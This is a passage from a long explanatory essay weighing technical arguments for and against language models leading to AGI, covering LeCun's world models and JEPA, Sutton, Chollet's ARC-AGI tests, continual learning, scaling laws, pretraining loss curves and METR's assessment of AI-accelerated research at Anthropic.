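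Early access to models also seems to give insiders less foresight than outsiders imagine. Matthew Rahtz, a research engineer at Google who signed the July statement, wrote that the recent pace had been "a shock" even after he had spent three years evaluating what AI models can do. His colleague Stephanie Chan, who has worked in AI for a decade, wrote that progress kept surprising her even as she revised her predictions. Seeing the next model a few months early helps insiders forecast the next few months. But whether language models will reach a limit before AGI depends on models that nobody has trained yet, so insiders have to argue from the same kinds of technical evidence as everyone else.

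## Technical arguments against the LLM path, with the replies

The best-known technical critics of the LLM path expect human-level AI, and most of them are trying to build it by other means:

| Critic | What LLMs lack, in the critic's view | What the critic is building |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | A model of the physical world that predicts the effects of actions | World models, at AMI Labs |
| Richard Sutton | Learning from the consequences of their own actions | Agents that never stop learning, at Oak Lab |
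| François Chollet | Efficiency in acquiring new skills | AI that searches for programs, at Ndea |
| Ilya Sutskever | Generalisation as good as a person's | A new approach, mostly secret, at Safe Superintelligence |
| Andrej Karpathy | Continual learning, among other things | No rival system when he made the criticism in 2025 |

All three are insiders. Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist, and Karpathy was on OpenAI's founding team and later led Tesla's self-driving work. Less famous researchers have changed direction too. The Associated Press's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) opens with Louis Castricato, a computer scientist who was in his eighth year of studying language models when he began to feel he was hitting a dead end.

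The critics disagree about what LLMs lack. LeCun wants machines to learn mostly by watching, while Sutton wants them to learn by acting.

### LeCun: text is the easy part

LeCun's central argument is that most information in the real world is much harder to predict than text. In Seoul in October 2026, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he accepted that predicting the next word works very well for programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable. As evidence that the real world is harder to predict, he pointed out that there are still no robots that can do a task without training for it, and no cars that can drive themselves everywhere, although any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice.

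Part of the difficulty is the number of possible outcomes. A language model chooses from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens, so it can give each one a probability. Even a tiny picture, 64 pixels by 64 in 16 colours, has 16^4096 possible versions, a number with more than 4,900 digits, and no network can list them all. A network that instead makes a single best guess for each pixel tends to produce a blurry average of everything that might happen next. Modern video generators avoid the blur by sampling one plausible future at a time. LeCun still objects that most of their computation goes to details, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree, that are useless for deciding what to do.

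He also argues from the amount of data. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports his claim that small children find out more by looking around them than any chatbot can from the internet's entire stock of writing. LeCun has long supported this with a rough calculation, which assumes that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second:

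16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes

A training set of 30 trillion tokens, at about three bytes each, contains about 90 trillion bytes. One person would need more than 100,000 years to read it.

The calculation shows that much data exists outside text, but not that intelligence requires it. Bytes measure the size of a signal rather than how much anyone can learn from it, and people who are blind from birth learn to talk, reason and find their way around without visual data. Developers also now train the leading models on images, sound and video as well as text.

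A language model that handles descriptions of the world well but has no usable picture of it would be better evidence. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese-language survey of research on world models, describes a 2024 experiment of this kind. Researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The model gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to make a detour, apparently because it had learned what journeys look like in words and had no internal map of the city.

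That model was trained only on directions, so the result may not apply to models with much broader training. A more recent result suggests the opposite. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic world models. It wrote down how each game worked as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state of play and plan its moves. Nobody had to build and attach a separate world model. LeCun could fairly reply that these games are easier to model than a kitchen, because they have exact rules and the player takes turns on a small grid.

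### World models and JEPA

The idea of a world model dates to at least 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind carries a small model of reality and of its own possible actions, which lets a person try out options before choosing one. In 2022 LeCun published a design for intelligent machines based on this idea.

His preferred way to learn such a model is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A network called an encoder turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers, its representation. A second encoder does the same for a part that the system has hidden, or for what happens next. A third network, the predictor, then tries to guess the second representation from the first, and training reduces the gap between them:

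loss = distance between predictor(encoder(*x*), *a*) and encoder(*y*)

Here *x* is what the system can see, *y* is what it must predict, and *a* indicates which part is missing or which action the system took. The loss never compares pixels, so the encoder can discard the leaves and keep the position of the car.

This freedom means the encoder could produce the same numbers for every video, which would make prediction perfect and the loss zero, but the encoder would learn nothing. JEPA designers have to prevent this collapse. One method is to take the targets from a slowly changing copy of the encoder, which the loss does not adjust directly.

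To plan, the system encodes a picture of its goal and runs many possible action sequences through the predictor. It chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal, carries out the first action, then looks again and repeats the process. Meta demonstrated this in June 2025 with V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. Meta reported that robot arms using it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in new surroundings 65% to 80% of the time.

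V-JEPA 2's result is good for so little robot data, but far from human-level intelligence. 蒋 reports that researchers have yet to show that the model's representations are rich enough for an agent to reason and plan in an open environment. Randall Balestriero, who has built JEPA models with LeCun, says the biggest unknown is how to tell whether the information the models extract is useful.

Danijar Hafner, who led Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4, doubts that a world model should compress reality so heavily. Dreamer 4 was trained on recordings of people playing the video game Minecraft. It learned to reproduce what the screen would show, then practised inside its own predictions. It learned to mine diamonds, which takes thousands of actions, in randomly generated worlds. Like people who want to scale language models, Hafner is confident in scaling, but for a different kind of model. He believes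 this approach will solve the central problems of robotics once it has enough data and computing power.

Other researchers doubt that world models of either kind will be enough. Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks scaling them up is unlikely to reproduce human thought, because people also reason about causes, test hypotheses and model other people's minds. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute worries that "world model" is becoming a label for whatever AI lacks. She thinks current AI also lacks metacognition, a sense of what it knows and how sure it should be. LeCun himself says world models are crucial but only one part of an intelligent system.

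Even if LLMs lack a good model of the physical world, nobody has shown that JEPA supplies one. A developer could attach a better world model to a language model, and whether the combined system still followed the LLM path would depend on which part did most of the cognitive work.

### Whether small errors add up

LeCun has another argument against language models, which he made in many talks from 2023 onwards. A model writes one token after another and bases each on the ones before, so a wrong token can lead the rest astray. If each step has a chance *e* of a fatal error, the chance of completing *n* steps without one is:

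P(success) = (1 − *e*)^*n*

With *e* = 0.01, the chance that the answer is still correct is 37% after 100 steps and about 0.004%, or one in 23,000, after 1,000 steps. By this reasoning, long answers are almost certain to fail even when each step is unlikely to be wrong.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that no error can be repaired. People make mistakes constantly and still finish long projects, because they notice most of them. If a system detects and repairs a share *r* of its errors, the formula becomes (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))^*n*. With *e* still at 0.01, the results change dramatically:

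| Share of errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0% |
| 95% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Agents can catch errors in several ways. They run their code, read the error message and try again. When Anthropic's models worked on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the checking program could reject a faulty step before anything else depended on it. Reinforcement learning on reasoning also helps, because a model earns more reward when it goes back and corrects itself than when it continues without correcting the mistake.

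METR found in May 2026 that the Mythos preview had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take an expert 3 hours and 6 minutes. If fatal errors occur at a constant rate, the same model should finish an eight-hour task about 56% of the time. If it writes 100,000 tokens during that task, it would make about one unrepaired fatal error per 174,000 tokens, roughly 1,700 times less often than in LeCun's example.

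The argument is partly right. In each row of the table, success still falls as tasks get longer, so any fixed rate of uncorrected errors eventually limits the length of task a system can complete. The limit will be tighter in work where mistakes go unnoticed for months, such as business strategy, than in programming. But it applies to any system that acts over many steps, including LeCun's. A JEPA planner that bases new predictions on its earlier ones also drifts from reality, and it corrects for this by observing its surroundings again after each action, as LLM agents do.

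### What language models can do with robots

LeCun's point about robots is harder to answer. The usual reply is that developers can teach a language model to act. In 2023 Google DeepMind took models that had learned from text and images on the web and trained them further to produce robot movements, coded as tokens. The result, RT-2, succeeded 62% of the time in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for the company's previous robot model. Knowledge from the web therefore helped with physical tasks, which suggests that it covers more than how people talk about bodies and objects.

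In 2025, Google followed RT-2 with Gemini Robotics, a version of its Gemini model trained to produce physical actions as well as text. Robots that run on such models are evidence for the broad reading of the LLM path.

However, LeCun's argument is about how quickly a machine can learn as well as how often it succeeds. The teenager in his example learns something new in a few hours, on unprepared roads. Neither RT-2 nor V-JEPA 2 showed a robot doing that. So robotics gives more support to his claim that something is missing than to his account of what it is.

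How much this matters also depends on the definition of AGI. Robotics is very important under the AI Impacts standard, which includes every physical job. Under definitions that cover only cognitive work, an LLM could reach AGI and still be unable to do physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

### Sutton: imitation is not experience

Sutton objects to where language models get their knowledge. A pretrained model learns what a person would probably write next. It takes no actions and receives no results, so real events can't correct its mistakes. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton said that such a model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He thinks intelligence comes from learning from what happens, as animals do.

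The standard reply is that developers now use reinforcement learning after pretraining. The difference is visible in how each method changes the network's parameters:

pretraining: change ∝ ∇ log *p*(the token a person wrote)

reinforcement learning: change ∝ (reward − average reward) × ∇ log *p*(the model's own attempt)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and ∇ log *p* is the direction the parameters must move to make that text more likely. In pretraining, the model moves towards whatever a person wrote, right or wrong. Reinforcement learning is a simple form of learning from consequences, because the model moves towards or away from its own attempts according to how well they worked. If two of eight attempts at a programming problem pass the tests, and a pass earns 1 point, the average reward is 0.25. The two successes get a weight of 0.75 each, and the six failures get −0.25 each.

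Sutton answers this well by pointing out that people choose the problems and write the tests, and that the learning ends when the company releases the model. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they defend a "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's knowledge will always be approximate, so the agent must keep updating it. They call synthetic data, or computer-generated training material, "a big mistake".

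The history of computer Go supports both sides. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 started by imitating human games and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and beat that version by 100 games to none. Sutton can argue from this that imitation was unnecessary. But a Go program can play millions of games against itself because the rules make a perfect simulator. According to Sutton's own hypothesis, the wider world has no such simulator.

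This leaves a practical problem for training without human text. An agent can learn from reward only if it sometimes succeeds. A network with random parameters will practically never write a program that passes a test, let alone find a mathematical proof, so there is no success to reinforce. Pretraining makes the model good enough that some attempts succeed. The dispute is about whether imitation is a useful starting point or sets a limit that later experience cannot overcome. The mathematical results of 2026 are evidence against a low limit, because the models could not have copied proofs that nobody had written.

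According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton estimates that LLMs amount to about a quarter of intelligence, which is a milder view than the phrase "dead end" suggests. By that estimate, a language model could be one component of AGI but could not provide most of its intelligence.

### Chollet: intelligence is efficiency in learning

Chollet argues that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In much simplified form:

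intelligence ≈ difficulty of the new tasks mastered ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

By this measure, a chess program trained for the equivalent of a thousand human lifetimes could be very skilled but barely intelligent. ARC Prize similarly defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to reward this ability. The first two versions show a few pairs of coloured "before" and "after" grids, and the system must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 uses games with no instructions. Its score compares the number of actions the system takes on each level with the number people need when they first play the game. A score of 100% therefore requires completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3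 Public*).

| Version | Early score | Recent high score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 33% before the 2024 contest | 98%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 24%, winner of the 2025 contest | 91.25%, winner of the 2026 contest |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026), standard software | 0.51% in March 2026 | 81.2%, Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, with a company's own adapter | not applicable | 100%, GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 |

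The scores for December 2026 come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms the contest result, which earned Yi-Chia Chen the main prize. The contests are harder than the companies' own tests in one respect, because entrants must run their systems offline on limited hardware.

Early results on ARC-AGI-1 are Chollet's best evidence. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and after four years of scaling, GPT-4o scored only about 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, scored 76%, and 88% with much more computing power. The best entry in that year's contest on the benchmark had reached 55.5%, according to ARC Prize (2024), which described the contest as a test of whether AGI needs new ideas.

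Chollet's side can say that beating his test did take new ideas, and that reasoning was one of them. ARC Prize (2025) called AI reasoning systems a technology "on par with the invention of LLMs", and still held that AGI would take new ideas. This history counts against the strict reading of the LLM path, but also against Chollet's remark of June 2024 that LLMs are an off-ramp, because researchers built the systems that beat his test by training language models further, without having to start again with something else.

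ARC-AGI-3 repeated the pattern much faster. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%, and the ARC Prize Foundation studied 160 of their runs to find out why (The Decoder, *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*). By September, Astra had reached 99.9% with OpenAI's adapter. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. It took more than five years for any system to score 85% on ARC-AGI-1, but less than six months on ARC-AGI-3 with adapters allowed.

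Part of the change came from the surrounding software rather than the model. Zeng and colleagues built software that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games with the official software and 95.35% with theirs, although the higher score uses the better of two runs for games that went badly at first. The failures of early 2026 were therefore poor evidence that the models could not learn new games.

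These methods also look similar to what Chollet has long recommended, which is to search for a short program that explains the examples, using a neural network to guide the search. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), a language model writes and tests such programs itself and scores 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. Chollet may have been right about the method but wrong about whether an LLM could carry it out.

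He can still object that the scores leave out most of the experience in his formula. Counting Astra's actions inside a game measures only what it learned there and omits its enormous earlier training. After March 2026, companies could also have trained their models on similar games. People start with far less practice of that kind. But they also start with a great deal of knowledge from evolution and childhood, and nobody knows how to measure that and a training set on the same scale.

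Small systems show that the grid puzzles do not require general intelligence either. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. Case and Danger's program, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, uses no neural network. It scored 13.33% on the public puzzles at $0.000035 each, whereas the winner of the 2025 contest scored 24% at $0.20 each, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Combining the program with that winner raised the score to 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. Case and Danger argue plausibly that adding symbolic methods can make learning far cheaper, though they do not want the field to abandon neural networks.

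ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. It has always described its tests as measures of the gap that remains, so it is fair to replace a test once models pass it, though believers in LLMs might complain that critics keep writing new ones. But passing a test should then count as evidence that the gap has narrowed, and the speed with which models passed the last one is a reason to give less weight to the argument that LLMs cannot handle novelty.

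### Karpathy: models do not keep what they learn

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it starts each conversation with the same abilities, whereas a new employee becomes much more useful over the first six months. Karpathy listed this among the main faults of AI agents when he spoke to Patel in October 2025. "They don't have continual learning," he said, adding that a user cannot simply tell a model something and expect it to remember. He also listed weak general ability, poor use of computers and limited handling of images and other inputs, and expected the problems to take about a decade to solve.

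Changing the parameters during use is difficult because learning something new can overwrite what a network already knew, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Networks can also lose the ability to learn. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Sutton and colleagues gave a network thousands of image-sorting tasks in succession, and its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. Their remedy, continual backprop, keeps resetting a few of the network's least useful units so that it always has fresh capacity. According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton thinks the ideas behind it make forgetting "totally curable". But the experiments used networks far smaller than a leading language model, so they do not show that the remedy works at that size.

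Engineers have worked around the problem by having agents take notes. In Frieder's system for ARC-AGI-3, an agent keeps files of the rules it has confirmed, the hypotheses it has ruled out and the scripts it can reuse. The files remain available when the model's context, the text it can take into account at once, fills up. The system never trains its parameters on the test games, yet it scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar gain for GPT-5.6 from keeping the model's earlier reasoning and condensing long histories.

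Language models work less well from notes than from memory, and ARC-AGI-3 measures the difference. The standard software lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while an adapter also preserves its reasoning. At its highest effort setting, Astra scored 62.7% with notes alone and 98.6% with the adapter. In December, GPT-6.2 Astra still lost about 30 points without its adapter, and Gemini 4 Argon lost 48. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 81.2% shows that some models can do well with notes.

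A job also lasts much longer than a game, years rather than hours. An agent that produces 100,000 tokens a day would fill a million-token context in ten days and then have to summarise or search its past. That may be enough for facts, such as which client dislikes phone calls, but it is less promising for skills that are hard to put into words, such as an editor's ear for a bad sentence. Companies could retrain their models every few months on all their agents' work, but a model trained this way still doesn't learn one particular job the way an employee does.

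The main question is whether AGI needs continual learning. If a model can already do nearly every desk job when it is released, it has less need to learn on the job, and keeping notes might be enough for what remains. But if jobs depend mostly on local knowledge that no training set contains, the lack of continual learning could keep LLMs from becoming AGI, however well they do on tests.

Karpathy has revised part of his criticism. In the October interview he said coding agents had been little help with his latest project, a small chatbot he had built from scratch. In January 2026 he wrote that he had gone from about 80% manual coding in November to about 80% agent coding in December. That is a large change within three months of predicting a decade of work, but it concerns how useful agents are and doesn't contradict what he said about memory.

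### Sutskever: models generalise worse than people

Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and called this the most fundamental problem. He was puzzled that models did very well on difficult tests but made elementary mistakes at work. He gave the example of a model that fixes one bug and introduces a second, then fixes the second by bringing back the first.

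Sutskever explained this with two imaginary students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He argued that models resemble the first student because companies train them on vast numbers of problems like those in the tests. People need much less practice and transfer more of what they learn. Sutskever suspected that this is due to some principle of learning that AI researchers have yet to apply. He estimated that a system that learns as well as a person is 5 to 20 years away.

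The reply is that broad training can make up for poor generalisation, and may even improve it. A model that has practised a million kinds of problem will rarely meet one unlike all of them. Two results give this reply some support. Astra learned most of the games in ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than a typical person, and in 2026 AI solved open mathematical problems that memorised techniques would not obviously have been enough to solve. But in games and mathematics a model can check its work or see at once whether a move succeeded, and Sutskever's complaint was about ordinary work, where it often cannot.

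Shortly after the interview, he clarified that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that something important would still be missing. This makes his position harder to refute than LeCun's argument about accumulating errors, because he expects scores to keep rising. A better test would be to give a model and a skilled person the same unfamiliar job, with the same few weeks of examples and feedback, and compare how much each improved.

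## Technical arguments for the LLM path, with the objections

The case for the LLM path starts from the idea that predicting text very well requires understanding what it is about. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the many techniques developers use mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data.

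A model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it. A program can store a token in −log₂ *p* bits if the model gave it probability *p*, so better predictions make smaller files. Data is often easier to compress if you understand what produced it. A table of planetary positions could fill a library, but someone who knows the laws of motion can recreate it from a few numbers. Similarly, a model that has worked out what a computer program does will predict the program's last lines better than one that knows only what code usually looks like.

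But a model can also predict well by learning shallow patterns. The model that learned New York taxi directions gave sensible routes until it had to make a detour. The argument for the LLM path therefore depends both on prediction continuing to improve and on better prediction bringing general ability.

### How prediction improves with scale

The first scaling laws for language models date from 2020. A team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, found that loss falls smoothly as computing power, data and parameters grow. In 2022 a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann fitted this formula:

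*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

*L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure what name a novelist will give a character. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. Hoffmann's team fitted the formula to real training runs and estimated the constants as *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28.

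The team's model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat an earlier DeepMind model that was four times its size but trained on about a fifth as much text. This result showed that developers had been making their models too large for their training data.

The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so a model with ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data needs a hundred times the computing power. Starting from Chinchilla, the formula gives:

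| Computing power | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | |
| 100× | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 | 0.123 |
| 10,000× | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.752 | 0.061 |
| 1,000,000× | 70 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 1.722 | 0.031 |

Each hundredfold increase in computing power yields half as much improvement as the one before. A shortage of good text would also limit what developers could gain from more chips. Even an infinitely large model would have a loss of about 1.78 if it were trained on only 14 trillion tokens.

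Recent training runs also show diminishing returns. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the coding-model company Magic, reports four runs, each with about ten times the computing power of the last. The loss on private code, in bits per byte, fell from 0.246 to 0.222, then to 0.202 and 0.194.

### From lower loss to general ability

No scaling law gives the loss at which a model could run a company or invent a theory. Raschka (2026) notes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that loss measures how well a model predicts the next token, not how well it solves tasks, though he finds the close correlation between the two fascinating.

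A model's average loss may not show what the model has learned. Suppose that predicting one token in 50 requires understanding a program, and that a new model raises the probability of the correct token in those cases from 10% to 50%. The average loss falls by only 0.032 (ln 5 ÷ 50), although the new model may understand programs that its predecessor could not. The loss would fall by the same amount if the new model had only become used to the programmers' style, making every correct token about 3% more probable.

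This explains how a small fall in loss can accompany a large gain in ability, and why nobody can infer the size of the gain from the loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

A very capable model can even have terrible loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to tokens that do occur, yet it could do almost any job.

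The argument from scaling is therefore an extrapolation. Models have become more capable across many fields as loss has fallen, so supporters expect further reductions in loss to produce the abilities that models still lack. That expectation is reasonable given the record so far, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

### The stall and the acceleration

In late 2024, news reports described disappointing results from the largest new models. Altman replied that "there is no wall". In December, Sutskever told a conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on.

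Figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 suggest that both men had a point, because its models kept improving while its pretraining nearly stalled. Zvi Mowshowitz observes on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, that the pretrained models behind GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss, although they were almost three years apart. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, but it was larger. Nearly all of OpenAI's other progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after pretraining, especially on reasoning.

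Then the loss began to fall quickly. OpenAI measured its models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of their training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main figures, which are easier to interpret as the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gives to the correct token:

| Point on the curve | Loss | Typical probability |
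|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| First groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

These losses are much lower than those from Hoffmann's formula partly because code is more predictable than ordinary text.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a little over five months at the new rate, compared with more than three years at the old one.

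Steady scaling cannot explain this. If developers multiply parameters and data by the same factors every year and change nothing else, Hoffmann's formula predicts a smaller improvement each year. OpenAI must have found better methods, increased its computing power unusually fast, or both.

On LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that much of the sudden improvement was delayed progress. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model, nicknamed Spud, that Brockman described as the product of two years of research, and it could then scale up quickly with computing power it had not been using for pretraining. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to late 2026, when the loss reached 0.76, it fell by an average of roughly 0.04 a year, about double the earlier rate rather than seven times. The steep part of the curve could end once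 OpenAI has caught up.

The measurements may also mislead. Mowshowitz reports in Don't Worry About the Vase that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the acceleration, but notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That could distort comparisons with the oldest models, though a change in 2024 would not produce a break in 2026. A larger share of code in the training data is a more plausible cause of distortion, because it would improve predictions of OpenAI's code without necessarily improving anything else.

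Anthropic has since published its own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The loss also falls over time, so OpenAI is not the only lab whose pretraining has improved.

### What loss does not measure

Pachocki proposed that companies use loss to agree on safety limits. Kaplan objected mainly that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, though he still calls it an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His objection also matters to anyone who uses loss to judge how close AGI is.

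Models with similar pretraining loss can differ substantially in capability. OpenAI's o3 had about the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o, but its capability score was 149 and GPT-4o's was 127, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

Loss can also improve without measured ability improving as suddenly. The best-known broad measure of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, says that the loss of OpenAI's models departs from its earlier trend while the ECI and a similar index do not. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use a series of output tokens. Loss is measured one token at a time,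 but a long task may take many thousands of tokens.

Pachocki acknowledges several weaknesses, including that nobody knows how low the loss can go. In Hoffmann's formula, this means *E* is unknown for OpenAI's code, so the loss could fall many more times or only a few more.

### Scaling or new methods?

Faster progress supports the strict reading of the LLM path only if it came from scaling an unchanged method. Most of the evidence suggests it came from changes in method.

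Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. In another analysis, Epoch AI tested four measures of progress and found that three had accelerated. The exception was based on WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such tasks. If so, the new methods improved the abilities that companies trained more than general intelligence, which is close to the point Sutskever made with his example of two students.

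Pretraining has changed too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using each year's published methods from 2019 to 2025, combined with each year's public data. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Data is a borderline case, since using more of it is scaling, but choosing and cleaning it better is an improvement in method. The experiment used roughly a hundred-thousandth of the computing power of Magic's largest run, so the proportions may differ in leading models. Magic says it matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, with about a fiftieth of the computing power.

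*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates, including a 2025 guess by Amodei, of how quickly better methods make training more efficient. All three imply a gain of about three to four times a year. Computing power also grows roughly fivefold a year, so the combined effect is equivalent to multiplying computing power by 15 to 20 each year. On a logarithmic scale, better methods account for between two-fifths and just under half of that growth.

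The progress of 2026 is therefore much better evidence for the broad reading than for the strict one. Raschka would like to see a chart of OpenAI's loss against the computing power used in training, which could still strengthen the case for scaling. Scale would explain the improvement if old and new models lay on one curve, but better methods would explain it if the new models lay well below the old models' curve.

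### How language models could find what they lack

Language models could also lead to AGI by helping researchers discover what is missing, one of the five meanings of "lead to" described earlier. Agents built on language models write the code for experiments, run them and analyse the results. Researchers can then test more ideas and sooner find better training methods, which produce models that are better at research. If this cycle continues, the agents may eventually do most of the research themselves. They might then solve problems such as continual learning, either by improving language models or by replacing them.

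The cycle might not need better pretraining. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that further training alone would turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers.

*留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The most important evidence about the whole cycle is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

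Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's estimate was only 1.4 when it included models from every developer. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

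Outsiders cannot check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on LessWrong, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Agents were too weak to have caused OpenAI's acceleration, so Anthropic's may come from the same benefit of reinforcement learning, gained later. According to Bot Mutiny, METR accepts that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but thinks AI explains most of the acceleration now.

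### How much faster researchers must be working

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

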